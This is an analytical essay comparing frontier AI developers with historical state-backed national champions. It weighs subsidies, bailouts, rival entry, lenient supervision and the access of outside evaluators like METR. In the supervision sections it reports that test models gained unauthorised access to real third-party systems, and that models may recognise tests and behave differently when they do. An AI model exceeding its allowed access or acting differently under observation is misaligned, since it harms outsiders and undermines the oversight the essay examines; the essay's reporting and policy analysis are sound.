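The quality of frontier models is also becoming harder to judge. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), by researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates these models, reports that their ability to do AI research is getting harder to measure. A customer can see whether a model writes working code, but can't easily tell how it would behave in a situation nobody has tested.

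### Five graded judgements

The grades below are judgements, and some rest on little evidence. The third row assumes that a government-backed project has already failed.

| Outcome | United States | Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm builds a product customers would choose | Likely | Likely, but behind the leaders | Uncertain |
| Aid outlasts its purpose | Uncertain | Likely | Likely |
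| The government keeps paying after a failure | Uncertain | Likely | Uncertain |
| Rivals stay out | Unlikely | Uncertain | Unlikely |
| Supervisors become lenient | Likely | Uncertain | Uncertain |

### A product that customers would choose

Public money usually helped to produce a competitive product when the firm had demanding customers, as Airbus did, or strong rivals at home, as Japan's computer makers did. NAMC, which had neither, lost heavily on its airliner.

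American AI developers have both, and they built their models before the government did much to help them. Public support therefore contributed little to their success, and it could still weaken them. Baer describes how it weakened two American airlines, Pan Am and TWA. They received few direct subsidies, but the government gave them good routes and mail contracts and limited foreign airlines' access to the country. After Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, both struggled to compete. Pan Am failed in 1991 and TWA in 2001. A ban on foreign AI models would similarly protect American developers from competition.

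Mistral already has customers who could buy elsewhere, so it has passed the easier part of this test. Catching the leaders will be harder. In Melitz's model of an infant industry, costs fall until there is nothing left to learn, so a latecomer eventually catches up. But in AI, the leaders are still learning too. According to jhallard, they learn from their users' behaviour, spend their revenue on more computing power, and use their own models to write software faster, and each advantage helps produce the next.

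Money alone may not be enough to catch up with the leaders. Meta hired leading researchers with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, but by early 2026 it had not regained its place among the best American developers. But jhallard put Chinese developers only about seven months behind the Americans then, so a determined follower can stay fairly close.

Japan's GENIAC programme divides its money among several developers, as the country did successfully with its computer makers. The newer plan for a single company is riskier, because it could commit Japan to one approach to AI, as MITI's Fifth Generation project did.

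### Aid that outlasts its purpose

Bull could not survive on its sales, and France rescued it again after promising that the previous rescue would be the last. Airbus had long since stopped needing public help, but it still had powerful sponsors and a rival that also received such help. It borrowed from the European Investment Bank in 2026, although it could probably have borrowed from ordinary lenders.

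Unlike Bull, the large American companies invest so heavily that no grant Congress is likely to approve would change their plans much. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on data centres and other capital goods in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for 2026 at $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). In the third quarter alone they spent more than $210 billion. At that rate, they spend about as much in a week as all the launch aid that a WTO panel found Airbus had received, ignoring inflation.

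Not all of this spending is for AI, and some of it builds capacity to rent to other companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two have much less income than the companies they rent from, so they depend on investors' confidence.

That confidence could weaken. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, puts planned 2026 spending by the four companies and SpaceX, which owns xAI, at up to $828 billion. In the third quarter, all five except Microsoft spent more on capital goods than their operations brought in, and some are looking to borrow more. On 30 October, fear about this spending helped cut the value of the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index by more than $1 trillion.

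Ordinary dependence on subsidies is therefore unlikely in the United States. Smaller favours, such as fast permits and cheap access to federal land, could still continue after the firms stop needing them. Pan Am and TWA came to depend on favours that hardly appeared in the budget.

Europe's position is different because the purpose of its support has no obvious end. If France backs Mistral to avoid relying on American models, it has a reason to continue for as long as those models are better. Mistral is funded mainly by private money today, so this is a forecast about what happens if investors lose interest. Japan's reasons are similar, and the state's payments to Rapidus have already grown well beyond what it plans to spend on the new AI company. GENIAC is easier to end because METI chooses the recipients in rounds and can decide not to hold another.

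### Paying for failure

Britain and France kept paying for Concorde because a treaty made it expensive to leave and because ministers were proud of the aircraft. France kept paying for Bull when closing it would have hurt employees and customers. Japan's government, by contrast, let Elpida go bankrupt.

AI develops so quickly that a weak firm should be found out sooner than Bull, whose captive customers hid its weakness for years. In a scenario invented by jhallard, the American government forces a developer to hand over a model. Rival companies have better models within three months, and within a year the one it took may be worse than what skilled hobbyists can run themselves. In reality, Mistral was behind its competitors within weeks of a major release.

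But a government can know that a firm is failing and still fund it. France had access to Bull's dismal 1992 accounts before it spent most of the rescue money. Because AI progresses faster, ministers would learn sooner that a developer was failing, but that would not give them a reason to act.

The short product cycle may help more by creating natural stopping points. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model finishes a bad project because it is already nearly complete, as Concorde was by 1974. An AI developer that has fallen behind must pay most of the development cost again for its next model, and its last model will be worth little by then. A government that refuses to fund the next model therefore gives up relatively little. It can also lease a data centre to someone else, whereas it could not lease out a half-built Concorde.

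In the United States, competitors would quickly replace a failed model or a small developer. The collapse of a large developer would be harder to ignore. Aleksandar Tomic, an economist at Boston College, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that if the technology giants sneezed, "the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". Developers have promised to buy computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars. jhallard describes a "bailout trap" in which the government guarantees those promises to protect the suppliers, then demands board seats and more oversight, which slow the company further.

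Seabright thought private companies were seldom too big to fail, but he made an exception for banks, because one bank's failure can bring down others. A large AI developer that owes money to much of the industry might be more like a bank than like Airbus. If investors doubt the White House's 2025 promise not to bail out AI developers, they may already be lending to them more freely.

France would probably rescue Mistral if private investors abandoned it, because the country has no other developer of that standing. Mistral's failure would do less harm because customers could keep using the open-weight models they had downloaded, but those models would soon be out of date. Japan is harder to predict, because it let Elpida fail but has guaranteed some of Rapidus's loans.

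### Rivals who stay out

This prediction has the least historical support. Neither Boeing nor Honda stayed out, and the danger seems to arise mainly when a government funds only one company.

The American government does not do that. The Pentagon gave contracts to four developers in 2025, and the price of computing power is a far greater barrier to newcomers than any public policy. This could change if the leading developers merged. Baer notes that four large companies now dominate American defence contracting, even though antitrust officials periodically questioned the mergers.

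Mistral has little protection in Europe, so foreign rivals have no reason to leave. A second European developer would have a harder time, because it would compete with Mistral for engineers, public orders and money from the same European funds. In Japan, several developers are competing for support, but the planned national company could reduce their number, since one of its backers, Preferred Networks, was itself an early recipient of GENIAC money.

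### Lenient supervision, and why it matters more here

Three of the four official inquiries found that one body both promoted an industry or firm and supervised it. In TEPCO's case the regulator also knew less about the reactors than the company did. Both conditions hold for AI in the United States.

On 29 September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*: "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open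 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to make the commitments binding.

This administration also restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June, so it is willing to intervene. But those were sudden decisions about particular models, and a company can face an export ban and still have no official inspecting its work a month later. The likely problem in the United States is weak routine supervision of every developer, much as Japan's nuclear regulator deferred to the whole electricity industry.

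Officials also depend on the companies to explain what went wrong. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into outsiders' computer systems during tests. According to a list of criticisms discussed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company then wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests. It later backed away from the letter. It also shared a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law and, in the critics' view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled both the letter and the bill better. Anthropic has clashed with the administration more than any other developer, so a company evidently does not need to be a national champion to try to shape the rules that will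 govern it.

Leniency is less certain in Europe, where the European Commission's AI Office does not answer to the French government. National governments could instead weaken the rules it enforces, as France, Germany and Italy tried to do in 2023. In Japan, METI funds the models. It has been lenient with TEPCO and helped Toshiba's managers against shareholders, so leniency would become likely if it also supervised the developers it funds. Japan separated such roles after Fukushima, at least for nuclear power.

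Most past champions harmed people mainly by wasting their taxes. TEPCO was the main exception, because people who had no part in its arrangements with the ministry lost their homes. An unsafe AI model could also harm people who have no part in its developer's arrangements with the state. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems, whose owners had not agreed to take part in the tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the internet.

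Lenient supervision can also lead to larger losses than a wasted subsidy, because an accident can harm outsiders. A government that wastes €3 billion on a champion loses €3 billion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lenient supervision adds a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that costs €10 trillion. The expected loss is €10 billion, but 999 times out of 1,000 the leniency causes no accident, and a minister may conclude that it carried no risk. Nobody knows the true probability or can estimate it from the record of past champions.

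### What outside reviewers can see

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. It rated the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed that part in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right,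 there will be less reason to believe the risk is low as models become more capable.

The review shows that an outsider can test a company's reasoning and publish an unwelcome answer. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither. Examples that the company had left out of the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

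But Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who relies on a company's report can find a bad argument in it, but will probably miss a fact that the company has missed too. For example, Anthropic was late to discover an eleven-month gap in the automatic filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists a problem that more documents would not solve, which is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may behave differently when they do.

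METR has since gained much better access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything about safety because some of the information would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. It therefore wants evaluators to see the information and report their conclusions.

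The public now has to take more on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could still state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, but readers can't check whether each redaction served it.

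Access did let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. The public report said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version said the company had plausibly already exceeded that factor. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

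The prospect of an outside check can also make a company examine its own conduct more closely. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

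Amodei has compared these embedded evaluators to the officials who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison because METR is small and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic on important points, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that it is no real check. But its powers are closer to FREP's than to a bank supervisor's. FREP, the private German body that examined Wirecard's accounts, could not order a forensic investigation.

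It also covers only the companies that grant access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but no European or Japanese developers.

### Which restraints still work

EU state-aid rules made France explain in public what it was paying Bull, and they also apply to Mistral. The United States and Japan have no equivalent. The rules would do little about safety, because they exist to protect competitors.

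Trade rulings are a weaker restraint on AI than they were on Airbus. WTO subsidy rules cover goods, and developers sell most AI as a service. The American case against Airbus also lasted from 2004 to the truce of 2021, far longer than an AI model stays current. The reasoning behind the rules may be more useful for AI than the procedure. Seabright defended the rules because countries that answer each other's subsidies can all end up worse off. Governments that relax safety rules to keep up with one another could also all end up worse off, and an international agreement on minimum standards would be the natural remedy.

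Export sales are a good test of frontier AI developers, as they were of national champions, because foreign companies can compare models from several countries before buying one. The American export controls in June interrupted this test for Anthropic and gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a domestic supplier, whatever its quality. Sales are also weak evidence of safety. Wirecard had investors worldwide, and most of them trusted its false accounts.

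Competition between firms is strongest in the United States. It keeps prices down and makes it hard for one developer to hide poor performance, but it may also push developers to release models before testing them properly. Amodei has long argued that a responsible leading company can raise standards for everyone, which he calls a "race to the top". Mowshowitz sets out this defence at length, along with critics' list of times when Anthropic seemed to put its lead first. The American vaccine programme is a better model, because its competing projects still needed a regulator's approval.

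A 1956 court settlement in the United States also restrained a favoured firm by forcing AT&T, the telephone monopoly, to license its patents without charge. Baer credits the settlement with encouraging competition in the young computer and microprocessor industries. The leading AI developers have no similar obligation. Mistral chooses to share its models' weights, which helps competitors but also means that it can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous.

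Separate supervisors are the most important restraint for safety, and the one AI most lacks. The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to one. American developers have METR and the audits they promised in the White House accord, but for now they can withdraw from both.

### The case against the comparison

A sceptic could accept the earlier history and still deny that it applies to frontier AI developers. Bull, Airbus and NAMC were weak firms that governments wanted to strengthen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became leaders with private money, and the US government has quarrelled with one of them and held back a launch by another. Theories about how years of subsidy affect a firm are of little use for predicting what these developers will do if they receive hardly any.

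A government may also be unable to keep a frontier developer alive the way France kept Bull alive. Bull's value lay in machines and software it owned. Much of an AI developer's value lies in researchers who can join a competitor within a month, and many of the most important are already rich. In jhallard's scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier, because its best people have left and its customers have followed. If that is right, a protected developer that fell behind would have little of value left within a year or two, rather than surviving for decades at public expense.

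Finally, no earlier champion made a product that sped up its own improvement. If AI is already making Anthropic's research almost twice as fast, a small lead could grow until nobody can close it, and the slow decline of Bull and the slow rise of Airbus would not be much of a guide.

This is a good reason to doubt that large American developers will become dependent on subsidies. It is weaker for Mistral and the planned Japanese company, which, like most past champions, are state-backed companies behind the leaders in their field. The empty-shell scenario also concerns a developer that resists the government. Researchers might stay at a company that welcomed public money, and even if the best ones left, ministers who had praised the company might keep funding it.

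Lenient supervision is no less likely if this argument is right. Wirecard grew without state subsidies, and TEPCO's regulators were lenient with it partly because they relied on its engineers. If AI does speed up its own development, officials will rely even more on the developers' engineers and have less time to notice a mistake.
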